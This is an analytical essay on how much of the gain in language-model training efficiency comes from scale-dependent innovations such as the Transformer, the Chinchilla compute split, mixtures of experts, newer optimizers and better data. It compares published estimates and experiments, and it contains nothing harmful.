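The gain first shrinks and then grows because the two rules agree at only one budget, near 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Kaplan's rule gives too small a model and too much text below that budget, and too large a model and too little text above it. Both mistakes waste more compute the further the budget is from that point. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, Kaplan's split leaves a removable loss of 0.53, of which 0.43 is due to the shortage of text. The Chinchilla split reduces the total removable loss to 0.43, with model size and amount of text contributing almost equally. That difference of 0.1 is equivalent to a factor of 3.7 in compute.

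Kaplan's and Chinchilla's rules divide compute differently between model size and training data, but the network learns in the same way from a given amount of text. On a plot of loss against compute, switching to Chinchilla's rule still looks much like adopting a better architecture. In very large runs under Kaplan's rule, the data term dominates and the removable loss falls only as C^(−0.076), compared with C^(−0.154) under Chinchilla's. At that scale, the gain from switching grows roughly with the square root of compute.

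Developers did not follow Kaplan's rule exactly, so it wasted less compute in practice than the bottom of the table suggests. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For the same compute, the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from Kaplan's paper would have given about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. Under Hoffmann's law, the Chinchilla gain is 11-fold over that hypothetical model, but only about 3-fold over GPT-3 as trained and about 4-fold over Gopher. Ho and colleagues similarly estimate a 2- to 4-fold compute saving for frontier models.

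Multiplying the Transformer's gain of 1,400 by 3.7 would count the improved split between parameters and data twice, because the fitted Transformer line already assumes a good split. Gundlach and colleagues divide their own figure of 1,309 into a factor of 352 for moving from the LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule for that split, and a factor of 3.7 for correcting the rule.

### The choice of reference algorithm

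When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which reference method analysts choose. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a modern Transformer with a mixture of experts every year, using the same recipe each time but increasing compute by about 4.1-fold a year, in line with the historical trend. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but by 0 per cent when measured against dense Transformers, which use their whole network for every token.

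Both rates come from the same chain of ratios:

C_LSTM/C_MoE = (C_LSTM/C_dense) × (C_dense/C_MoE)

Each C is the compute that a method needs to reach the new model's loss, and MoE stands for mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues assume the last ratio is 2 at every scale, so all the growth is in the first ratio. The rounded fits give roughly the right rate for that growth. When compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical Transformer's gain over the LSTM is multiplied by 4.1^0.33, or about 1.6, each year. The modern Transformer's slightly steeper line gives about 1.7.

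If the reference were instead a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule, the same models' gain would follow a third pattern, shrinking until budgets reached about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and then growing at an increasing rate.

The figure of exactly zero depends on the assumption that a mixture of experts gives the same gain at every scale, which may be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from the literature and did not test it. Forethought points to two later studies in which the gain over dense models rises with compute. The gain was 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong announcement, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, argues from another study that the gain is 3-fold for networks that use an eighth of their parameters per token and 6-fold for those that use a thirty-second. The commenter adds that such networks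 need three to six times as many tokens per active parameter as dense networks, so comparisons that train both designs on the same text understate their advantage.

The growth rate against dense Transformers would stay at zero if the gain were a constant 3 or 6, but it would be positive if the gain rose with compute. The mixture of experts would then be another old idea whose benefit grows with compute budgets. The general point holds under either objection, because an analyst could always take last year's best method as the reference and find no progress in a field that had only scaled up.

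Effective compute also depends on which algorithm is used as the reference. Giving a Transformer ten times as much compute raises its effective compute tenfold when measured against the Transformer, but about 21-fold when measured against the LSTM, because the Transformer's gain over the LSTM also roughly doubles. The model and its loss are the same in both cases. A forecast stated in effective compute therefore means little without a reference algorithm.

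### Whether growth in an old innovation's benefit is progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects to recording yearly gains for a field that switched to Transformers once and then only bought more chips, calling this "super confusing." On this view, the growth should be credited to compute. Otherwise, measured algorithmic progress could continue without any researchers, as long as budgets kept rising. Ho comes close to this position in the 2026 review for Epoch AI, writing that fast measured progress may have little to do with further innovation.

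One argument for counting these growing benefits as algorithmic progress is that algorithmic progress is supposed to measure compute saved. A developer who trains a Transformer with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP avoids an LSTM run more than a thousand times larger, and this saving is bigger than it was at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Computer scientists are used to gains of this kind. A sorting method that takes n·log₂(n) steps instead of n² saves a factor of about 100 on a list of a thousand items and about 50,000 on a list of a million. Ho and colleagues cite Sherry and Thompson's survey of more than 100 families of algorithms, which found that better algorithms mattered more as problems grew. It would be odd to keep valuing the sorting method at a factor of 100 as lists get longer, even though the method itself hasn't improved.

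Not counting the growth is also awkward because the credit for an invention would then depend on when researchers discovered it. The Transformer would get credit for a gain of about 60-fold if researchers had introduced it when budgets stood at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but 1,400-fold if they had introduced the same design at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Forethought similarly notes that an algorithm worth a factor of 3 today might be worth 100 if researchers find it later and apply it to larger runs.

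Treating the gain as a function of both time and compute avoids having to choose. If f_t(C) is the gain of the best methods known at time t over a fixed reference, then

growth rate of the gain = (growth of ln f_t at fixed C) + ε · (growth rate of C)

where ε is the percentage rise in the gain for each 1 per cent rise in compute. The first term comes from new methods and the second from applying existing ones at a larger scale. Byrnes counts only the first, while someone asking how much compute the field has saved relative to its old methods should count both. For the Transformer's gain over the LSTM, ε is about 0.33. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the second term alone adds about 59 per cent a year even if the first is zero.

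The distinction matters most when someone projects a historical rate into a period when compute might not grow. Using the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought reports that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 if training compute follows its actual path, but only 155-fold if it is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP. With compute held fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Even that slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

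## What controlled experiments attribute to each innovation

Most of the evidence on how much the Transformer improved on the LSTM comes from very small training runs. Gundlach and colleagues ran two sets of experiments on C4, a public collection of cleaned web text. In the ablations, they reverted one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much extra compute the older component needed. In the scaling experiments, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and compared how fast the loss fell. Experiments like these can hold the training text fixed while one component changes, which a fit to published results can't do. But the conclusions people quote from them are about runs at least ten thousand times larger.

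### Removing one component at a time

The Transformer in the ablations had 3.6 million parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, using about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 200 million times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues tried at least three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, for every variant because a good component can look bad at the wrong learning rate. They then compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about one in 200.

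| Change | What the component does | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization after each step → before it | Keeps the numbers inside the network at a stable size | 1.87 |
| SGD → AdamW | Converts the model's errors into changes to its parameters | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal → rotary position encoding | Marks where each token stands in the passage | 1.44 |
| GeLU → SwiGLU | Provides the nonlinear step in each layer | 1.17 |
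| LayerNorm → RMSNorm | Normalizes with a simpler calculation | 1.09 |
| Older → newer learning-rate schedules | Raises and lowers the learning rate during training | under 1.05 |

Each of these changes yields less than a twofold gain. Gundlach and colleagues also noticed that papers introducing a component tend to report a larger gain for it than later papers that compare it with other components.

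Some of these figures may be too low for large runs. Gundlach and colleagues expect the benefit of rotary encoding to depend on passage length. AdamW's advantage depends on the batch size, which is the amount of text the model processes between updates to its parameters. They used a batch size of 64, at which SGD works tolerably well, and found that it did very poorly above 128. Developers of frontier models need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so using SGD would probably multiply the compute they need by far more than 1.67. The gap between AdamW and SGD barely changed as the test models grew, but the batch size stayed the same, so those runs could not have revealed this effect.

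### Gains that do not multiply

Analysts usually multiply such figures to get a total. To check whether this works, Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer, the historical Transformer in the scaling fits described earlier. It uses the older GeLU activation function and older versions of the normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from the separate ablations predicts that the modern model should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. For the move from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplication predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

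Their explanation is that components work best with the parts they were designed for. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Similarly, AdamW helps Transformers, but the builders of the best LSTMs mostly used other optimizers.

The comparisons that start from the retro Transformer and from the LSTM are less independent than they look. For the step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer, the predicted gain is 6.1 (21.7 / 3.55) and the measured gain is 5.9 (7.9 / 1.33). The whole shortfall therefore comes from the four refinements, and its size depends on the method of measurement. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from fitted scaling lines. If Gundlach and colleagues had used individual training curves, the gains would have been 2.7 from retro to modern and 5.9 from LSTM to modern. The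 step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer would then be worth 2.2, and multiplying the separate gains would predict a total of 7.8, only about a third more than the measured 5.9. The gains probably overlap, but these experiments don't show by how much.

The total at this scale is modest, even with generous allowances. In the paper's first version, Gundlach and colleagues used factors from the literature: 2 for a mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives about 76. Ho and colleagues' extrapolated gain of 22,000 is nearly 300 times as large.

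### The account for 2023

To see whether larger runs could explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 11.2 million, each at eight widths. They then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the compute of leading models in 2023.

| Innovation | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the logarithm of the total | Basis |
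|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% | Extrapolated from small runs, adjusted for Kaplan's rule |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% | Calculated from Hoffmann's fitted law |
| Everything else | about 2.6 | 12% | Small ablations and the literature |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% | |

Because the gains multiply in this account, each share is a percentage of the logarithm of the total gain. The two scale-dependent changes together make up 88 per cent. The remaining factor of 2.6 is close to the product of the 1.33 measured for the refinements and the 2 assumed for a mixture of experts.

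Many commentators still quote the first version of the paper, which attributes 91 per cent of the gain at 2025 compute to the same two changes. Forethought uses that version's totals, and Ho uses its yearly rate of 2.23-fold in the review for Epoch AI. The revised total works out at about 2.1-fold a year over 11 years.

The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think that data selection, tokenizers and many small untested innovations could make up the difference. But Ho and colleagues' total covers 2014 to 2023, whereas Gundlach and colleagues count from 2012. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the longer period would give a total of about 200,000, and the unexplained factor would be about 60. The older estimate is also too uncertain to be much of a test of the revised total, since its 95 per cent interval includes a total of 100.

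### Similar tests on larger models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested some of the same components in nanoGPT, a public reimplementation of GPT-2. They trained models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They calculated each variant's gain by dividing the number of steps the unmodified model took by the number the variant needed to reach the same loss.

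| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three changes compute-independent and report a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold in their summary. But the gain falls to 1.8-fold when the model roughly doubles in size, so on this evidence the changes are not scale-independent. The drop may be due to training length. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but the full-size nanoGPT needs about 600,000 to finish learning, so the larger model probably stopped at an earlier stage of its training. The experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of stopping early.

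They call the last two changes compute-dependent because these hurt performance in the smaller model and make little difference in the larger one. The trend fits the label, but neither change showed a benefit. They also list a gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model, but by their definition it should be above 1, because the loss was 3.42, against 3.54 for the unmodified model.

Unlike in the other experiments, the combined gain is close to the product of the separate gains. That product is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger one, while the measured gains are 3.48 and 1.80. This fits the Model T explanation, because Sanderson and colleagues added components to an old design, while Gundlach and colleagues removed them from a new one.

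Sanderson and colleagues estimated the Transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold from the training compute reported in the 2017 translation paper that introduced it, not by testing it against an older network. They compared 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the basic Transformer with 7.7 × 10¹⁹ for an earlier system, a ratio of 23. A larger Transformer matched a rival system with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10²¹, a ratio of 52. That rival was an ensemble of convolutional networks, which combines the predictions of several models, so the comparison is weak evidence of the gain over LSTMs. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a 91-fold gain at 2017 compute budgets. Both estimates are well above the 9.6-fold gain that Ho and colleagues fitted to published results.

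### How far the lines extend

Ho describes Gundlach and colleagues' estimate as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". That figure refers to the Transformer's compute. An LSTM that matched the Transformer would need about 10²⁵ FLOP, but the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷, so the estimate extends the LSTM's line by eight orders of magnitude. In the first version, Gundlach and colleagues fitted the lines only to results from 10¹⁶ FLOP upwards, so they estimated the LSTM's slope from less than one order of magnitude of compute.

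The experiments show only a small part of the rise directly. With the rounded fits, the retro Transformer's gain over the LSTM is about 7 at a loss of 5.3 and about 13 at a loss of 4.8, which is about as low as the fitted line predicts an LSTM can reach with 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gain seems to grow, but any growth beyond that rough doubling assumes that both lines stay straight.

Small changes in slope have a large effect, as with the rounding of the LSTM's exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive their estimate is to the gap between the exponents, it ranged from 485 to 35,860 in one analysis and from 17 to 2.16 million in another. A gain of 17 would be little more than they found in the small runs, and a gain of 2.16 million would be far more than seems necessary to explain the historical record. The published total of 3,360 is near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic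 scale.

The slopes also depend on the assumed irreducible loss of 1.9, which other researchers have put at between 1.68 and 2.01 on similar text. Gundlach and colleagues reply that when they fitted this value, allowing anything from 1.3 to 2.2, it came out close to 1.9 for all three kinds of network. They also say that their runs are only slightly smaller than those in the papers that first explored many of these innovations. That is a fair defence of the ablations, but those papers did not extrapolate to 10²² FLOP. According to Ho, who spoke to the lead author, the team had little compute.

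Evidence from other groups is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs. They also cite a 2022 study of translation in which Bansal and colleagues compared several Transformer designs and Transformer–LSTM hybrids and found little difference in how fast the loss fell with more data. Much of the theoretical literature attributes scaling exponents mainly to the data, which would mean that architecture has little effect on them.

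### Whether the LSTM had a fair chance

If the LSTMs in these experiments were badly tuned, some of the Transformer's advantage would be an artefact. Tuning that was equally bad at every model size would raise the LSTM's loss curve without changing its slope. Bad tuning would create a false dependence on scale only if it got worse as the models grew.

The number of layers could have this effect. Gundlach and colleagues made their Transformers deeper as they made them wider, but gave every LSTM a single layer. They defend the choice by reporting that one layer beat two at both the smallest and the largest sizes they tested. They also cite Melis and colleagues, who found that the best number of layers rises only slightly with size. But their own largest LSTM had 11.2 million parameters, so the test is weak evidence about LSTMs with billions.

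They did make some effort to help the LSTM. They took its settings from Melis and colleagues, who set out to tune LSTMs carefully, and turned off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network to stop it from memorizing a small collection of text. Dropout is unnecessary with plenty of text, and removing it cut the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. That improvement is larger than most published innovations produce, so the result can depend heavily on such settings.

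*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) shows the same danger in a comparison of optimizers. It tested one way of setting weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. At small scale, the method's reported advantage shrank by about 90 per cent once the older method was tuned equally carefully. The remaining advantage was real, and it grew from about 10 to about 21 per cent of the original gap as the models became eight times larger. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore inflate a gain that also depends on scale, and the Transformer's gain over the LSTM may be such a case.

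Gundlach and colleagues also left out LSTM variants from after 2018, including recent designs intended for large models. This is reasonable for measuring progress since 2012, because the plain LSTM was available then. But the 352-fold gain doesn't measure what the field would have lost without the Transformer, because researchers would presumably have kept improving LSTMs or found something else.

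### Innovations outside the account

The account omits post-training and includes no experiments on data or tokenizers. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that a poor tokenizer can raise training costs by 68 per cent, but they leave tokenizers out of the 2023 total because the historical evidence is thin. They say their list of innovations isn't exhaustive. Adding more scale-independent innovations would raise the total and lower the share due to the two large changes. If such innovations filled the whole 6.5-fold gap, the scale-dependent share would fall from 88 to about 72 per cent.

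They also did not test each refinement at several scales. They compared the retro and modern Transformers as whole packages and found nearly the same slope, which they treat as strong evidence that every refinement is scale-independent. But the overall gain can stay constant even if one refinement becomes more valuable with scale and another becomes less valuable. Sanderson and colleagues' results for layer normalization and rotary encoding suggest that some of these gains may shrink with scale.

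### Mixtures of experts

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that a mixture of experts saves a factor of 2 in compute at every scale. Tian, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Greater Leverage*, 2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters to compare mixtures of experts with dense Transformers. They first worked out the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute for each kind of network. The gain over dense models grew with compute, and it also grew as the network used a smaller fraction of its experts for each token.

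For their most efficient design, which uses about 3 per cent of its experts at a time, they predicted a gain of more than 7-fold at 10²² FLOP. They tested this by training a 17.5-billion-parameter mixture of experts that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token. Its final loss was within about 0.01 of that of a dense 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens, and it averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks, against the dense model's 44.0. The dense model scored much higher on one set of hard reasoning tasks, 48.0 against 35.7. The test supports the predicted gain at one scale, but a single pair of models can't show that the gain grows with scale.

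In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) estimated much larger gains of 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and over 40-fold beyond 10²⁵, based on more than 100 runs. Their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, so the upper figure is a long extrapolation. Another reason for caution is that their formula has an irreducible loss of 0.47, far below the usual 1.7 to 2.0. Tian and colleagues suggest that the estimated gains were higher partly because Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser network and the same training settings at every scale.

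In 2022 Clark and colleagues had concluded the opposite, that the advantage of a mixture of experts fades as models grow and eventually disappears. They trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Larger models need more text, and a mixture of experts needs more than a dense model trained with the same compute, so the larger mixtures were increasingly undertrained. Both later groups attribute the result to this, and the trend reversed when they increased the amount of text with model size. The choice of what to hold constant can therefore affect whether an innovation appears to depend on scale.

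The advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows slowly with compute compared with the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which roughly doubles with each tenfold increase. Tian and colleagues' fitted formula implies growth of about a quarter for each tenfold increase, and Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply about 15 per cent. A theoretical analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) identifies conditions in which extra experts mainly change the constant in a scaling law rather than the exponent. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reports that the benefit also varies widely between tasks.

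Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to nearly 12,000 and the scale-dependent share from 88 to about 97 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues reply that the better ways of scaling up the number of experts may well be scale-dependent but came after the period they studied. Their reply seems right for an account that ends in 2023, but these later methods matter more for the comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, where the switch to Transformers can't explain any of the gain. Extended to DeepSeek-V3's compute, Tian and colleagues' formula gives about a 12-fold gain for their best design, which would cover only a small part of a millionfold difference.

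### Newer optimizers

Muon, an optimizer introduced in 2024, is a useful test of whether recent innovations depend on scale. It treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the update across the matrix's directions, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models whose developers used Muon.

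*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes conflicting estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW. One group found a gain of about 1.4-fold when they scaled the settings carefully, and another found that Muon needs only 52 per cent of AdamW's compute. A third found that the gain shrinks as models grow, to about 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion parameters. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs 48 to 52 per cent of AdamW's compute, with slightly better results in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes steady gains to carrying settings correctly from small models to large ones.

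The most pessimistic forecast is in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), where fitted scaling laws predict that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The predicted losses are 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. This difference is smaller than the typical errors of the fits, which are 0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW, so Muon could still be slightly better.

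The follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports a gain of about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version that directly controls the size of the parameter matrices gained 20 to 30 per cent, and its lead grew with longer training. In an 8-billion-parameter run, this version's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both by hand. The decline in Muon's gain with model size may therefore come from how people used Muon rather than from the basic method.

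None of this shows convincingly that Muon changes the scaling exponent. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) notes that some earlier comparisons fitted loss against compute alone, without accounting for model size. In a theoretical study, *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026), the optimizer affects how fast a model learns per step but not how its best achievable loss falls with more data. That agrees with the constant gap Gundlach and colleagues found between AdamW and SGD. Even if Muon's gain changes with scale, it has stayed between about 1.1 and 2 in these language-model tests, far too small to alter an account dominated by a factor of 352.

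Muon can also save a larger share of training steps than of training time, because its updates take longer to calculate. In the small language models tested in *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW from the same data, but AdamW reached a lower loss in the same training time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar pattern for image generators with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters, where the extra calculation cancelled some or all of Muon's advantage. FlashAttention, by contrast, saved no training steps in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, but it cut the training time from 484 minutes to 320 by making better use of the chip's memory.

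## Better data as the source of the gains

Experiments that swap optimizers or network designs hold the training text fixed, so they can't measure the contribution of better text. Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and algorithmic progress, counting whatever compute doesn't explain as algorithmic. In August 2025, AI researcher Beren Millidge split that remainder into algorithms and data, and argued that data had contributed much more than algorithms over the preceding three years or so.

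### Similar designs, different text

Millidge's main example compares two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Qwen3 performs far better, although Millidge calls their architectures and training set-ups practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that teach the skills benchmarks measure. Millidge thinks that matching Qwen3 by training on Llama 2's kind of text would take many orders of magnitude more compute, even with an unlimited supply of that text.

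Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, so this comparison doesn't hold compute fixed, and some of Qwen3's lead comes from longer training. The choice of models also favors the data explanation, because other models have changed more in design. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a comment on Byrnes's essay, lists many such changes in DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including hundreds of small experts, compressed attention and training to predict several tokens at once. The Phi models, which Microsoft trained largely on synthetic text, are better evidence because they improved at small, roughly fixed sizes. Millidge also predicts that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would do much worse on every benchmark, but nobody has released such a model.

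Spending on data is also part of the case. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-written examples and training tasks, each had revenue of around $1 billion, most of it apparently from large AI companies. The buyers clearly think the data is worth having, but the revenue doesn't show how much compute it saves. Much of this data also goes into post-training, which most published measurements of algorithmic progress leave out. Millidge describes the essay as drawn from experience and "theoretically just vibes". That seems fair, since the claim that data accounts for *most* of the gain is a judgement, although the similar designs and the spending are facts.

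Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores over the twentieth century. Models do better on tests partly because their training increasingly resembles the tests. Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody measures that. Some of the apparent efficiency gain may therefore be a change in what models are good at. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since models also improve at tasks outside their training. A reply to *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* on the forum LessWrong cites Anthropic's Claude getting better at the video game Pokémon.

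### Seven recipes crossed with seven corpora

Millidge proposed testing this directly by training an old recipe and a new one on both old and new data, all with the same compute. Dwarkesh Patel, an interview podcast host, and Jerry Han published a larger version of the test in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe (the architecture, optimizer, starting values and tuning rules) and one public corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The corpora run from OpenWebText, the public version of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb.

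Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Comparing loss would have been unfair, because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its own training data. Every run used the same tokenizer, batch size and passage length.

The compute-equivalent gains come from experiments at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, the balance between parameters and tokens was tuned, with at least three random seeds per point. The gains are based on the smallest budget at which a newer recipe or corpus reached the score of the 2019 one.

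| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Total gain | Gain per year | Range per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 12.0 | 1.51 | 1.45–1.57 |
| Model recipe | 3.7 | 1.24 | 1.19–1.29 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |

The figure of 15 comes from compounding the joint rate over six years.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of seven recipes and seven corpora, once each, at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The results show whether a new recipe helps equally on old and new text. They fitted a simple additive model in which each score is an average, plus an effect of the recipe, plus an effect of the corpus. It explained 88 per cent of the variance, and they conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent. The other 12 per cent mixes real interactions with noise, and a single run per combination can't separate them.

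Even if the effects on scores add up, the compute savings don't multiply. Multiplying the separate savings of 12.0 and 3.7 gives 44, almost three times the joint gain. This may be because very small models score close to chance on such tests, so their scores barely rise with compute and large savings are hard to see. The improvements may also partly overlap.

The credit data should get depends on whether the new corpus or the new recipe is counted first. Suppose that Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other component held at its 2019 version. If the corpus comes first, it contributes 12-fold and the recipe adds only 1.25-fold. If the recipe comes first, it contributes 3.7-fold and the corpus adds about 4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 per cent of the total gain in the first order and 52 per cent in the second, an average of 72 per cent.

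Patel and Han acknowledge that their largest runs used about 330,000 times less compute than DeepSeek-V3, and that some features of newer recipes, such as OLMo-2's extra normalization, may matter mainly in large runs. They tuned little besides the peak learning rate, so they think the uncertainty about model recipes is larger than their error bars show. They also left out better tokenizers, synthetic data and text written by paid experts. These omissions could help explain why their joint rate of 1.57 is far below the threefold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

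How datasets rank also depends on the benchmark. Models trained on the Pile did much worse on everyday multiple-choice questions in English than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, little of which helps a model answer such questions. A programming test might well have favored the Pile.

### Gains in loss and gains in test scores

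A reader of the article argued that Patel and Han should have measured something like perplexity instead. The two measures could give quite different answers, because filtering and synthetic exercises are meant to improve useful abilities rather than the prediction of arbitrary text.

This may explain how Gundlach and colleagues, who measure gains in loss, could account for so much of the historical gain with so little help from data. In the discussion of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, a commenter noted that the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper explained all but a factor of 3 of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues extrapolated. The commenter added that the 22,000 figure also comes from loss, so better data might hardly affect it, and data's contribution isn't necessarily limited to the remaining factor of 3. A coauthor replied that the team doesn't claim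 data fills the gap, and that the relationship between loss and test performance is poorly understood.

The NanoGPT speedrun contest shows how much faster training can get without better text. Competitors train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus, as quickly as they can on eight chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 people between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup, through changes to the architecture, attention, optimizer and low-level software. Some of these changes make the chips run faster without reducing the number of operations, so the saving in FLOP is smaller. Even so, progress measured by this contest would not appear to come mostly from data.

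### The cost of matching GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat is instead judged on test scores. Entrants have to beat GPT-2 on CORE, a combination of 22 tests, and may change the corpus. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes roughly splits the 600-fold fall in cost since 2019 by source and attributes the largest share to data.

| Source | Factor | Share of the logarithm of the total |
|---|---|---|
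| Better data | 8 | 33% |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 25% |
| Running the software more efficiently | 2.5 | 14% |

Cheaper hardware and more efficient software do not reduce the number of operations needed for training. Excluding them leaves a 40-fold saving in training compute, or about 1.7-fold a year over seven years. Better data contributes a factor of 8 and other changes a factor of 5, so data accounts for 56 per cent of the saving on a logarithmic scale. The yearly rate is plausible, since METR cites two other analyses of progress since GPT-2 that both put it at 1.6 to 1.7. There is much less evidence for the factor of 8. Byrnes argues only that carefully selected educational pages must teach reasoning and knowledge far better than pages that Reddit users liked.

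In March 2026 Karpathy replaced nanochat's training corpus, FineWeb-Edu, with Nvidia's ClimbMix, and nanochat's *Leaderboard* records a drop in training time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. On a logarithmic scale, that 1.37-fold gain is about 60 per cent of the improvement from 3.04 to 1.80 hours between late January and 9 March. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because the new run also used a slightly smaller model and more tokens per parameter.

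A newer corpus doesn't automatically help. Karpathy had already tried several others, including the general version of FineWeb, and all gave worse results. Small differences are also hard to detect. Seven identical runs on ClimbMix scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.2565. Even changing the order of the text affected the score.

### Teachers whose compute goes uncounted

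Synthetic data can produce larger savings than filtering, but part of the saving may be an accounting error. The clearest case is distillation, in which developers train a small model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). They can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that came next. They can also train it on text the teacher generated.

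In the 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 per cent of the compute. This is a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if BERT has already been trained. If training BERT took 100 units of compute, training both models took 103, so distillation would have saved no training compute for anyone who started from scratch and wanted only one model of that quality.

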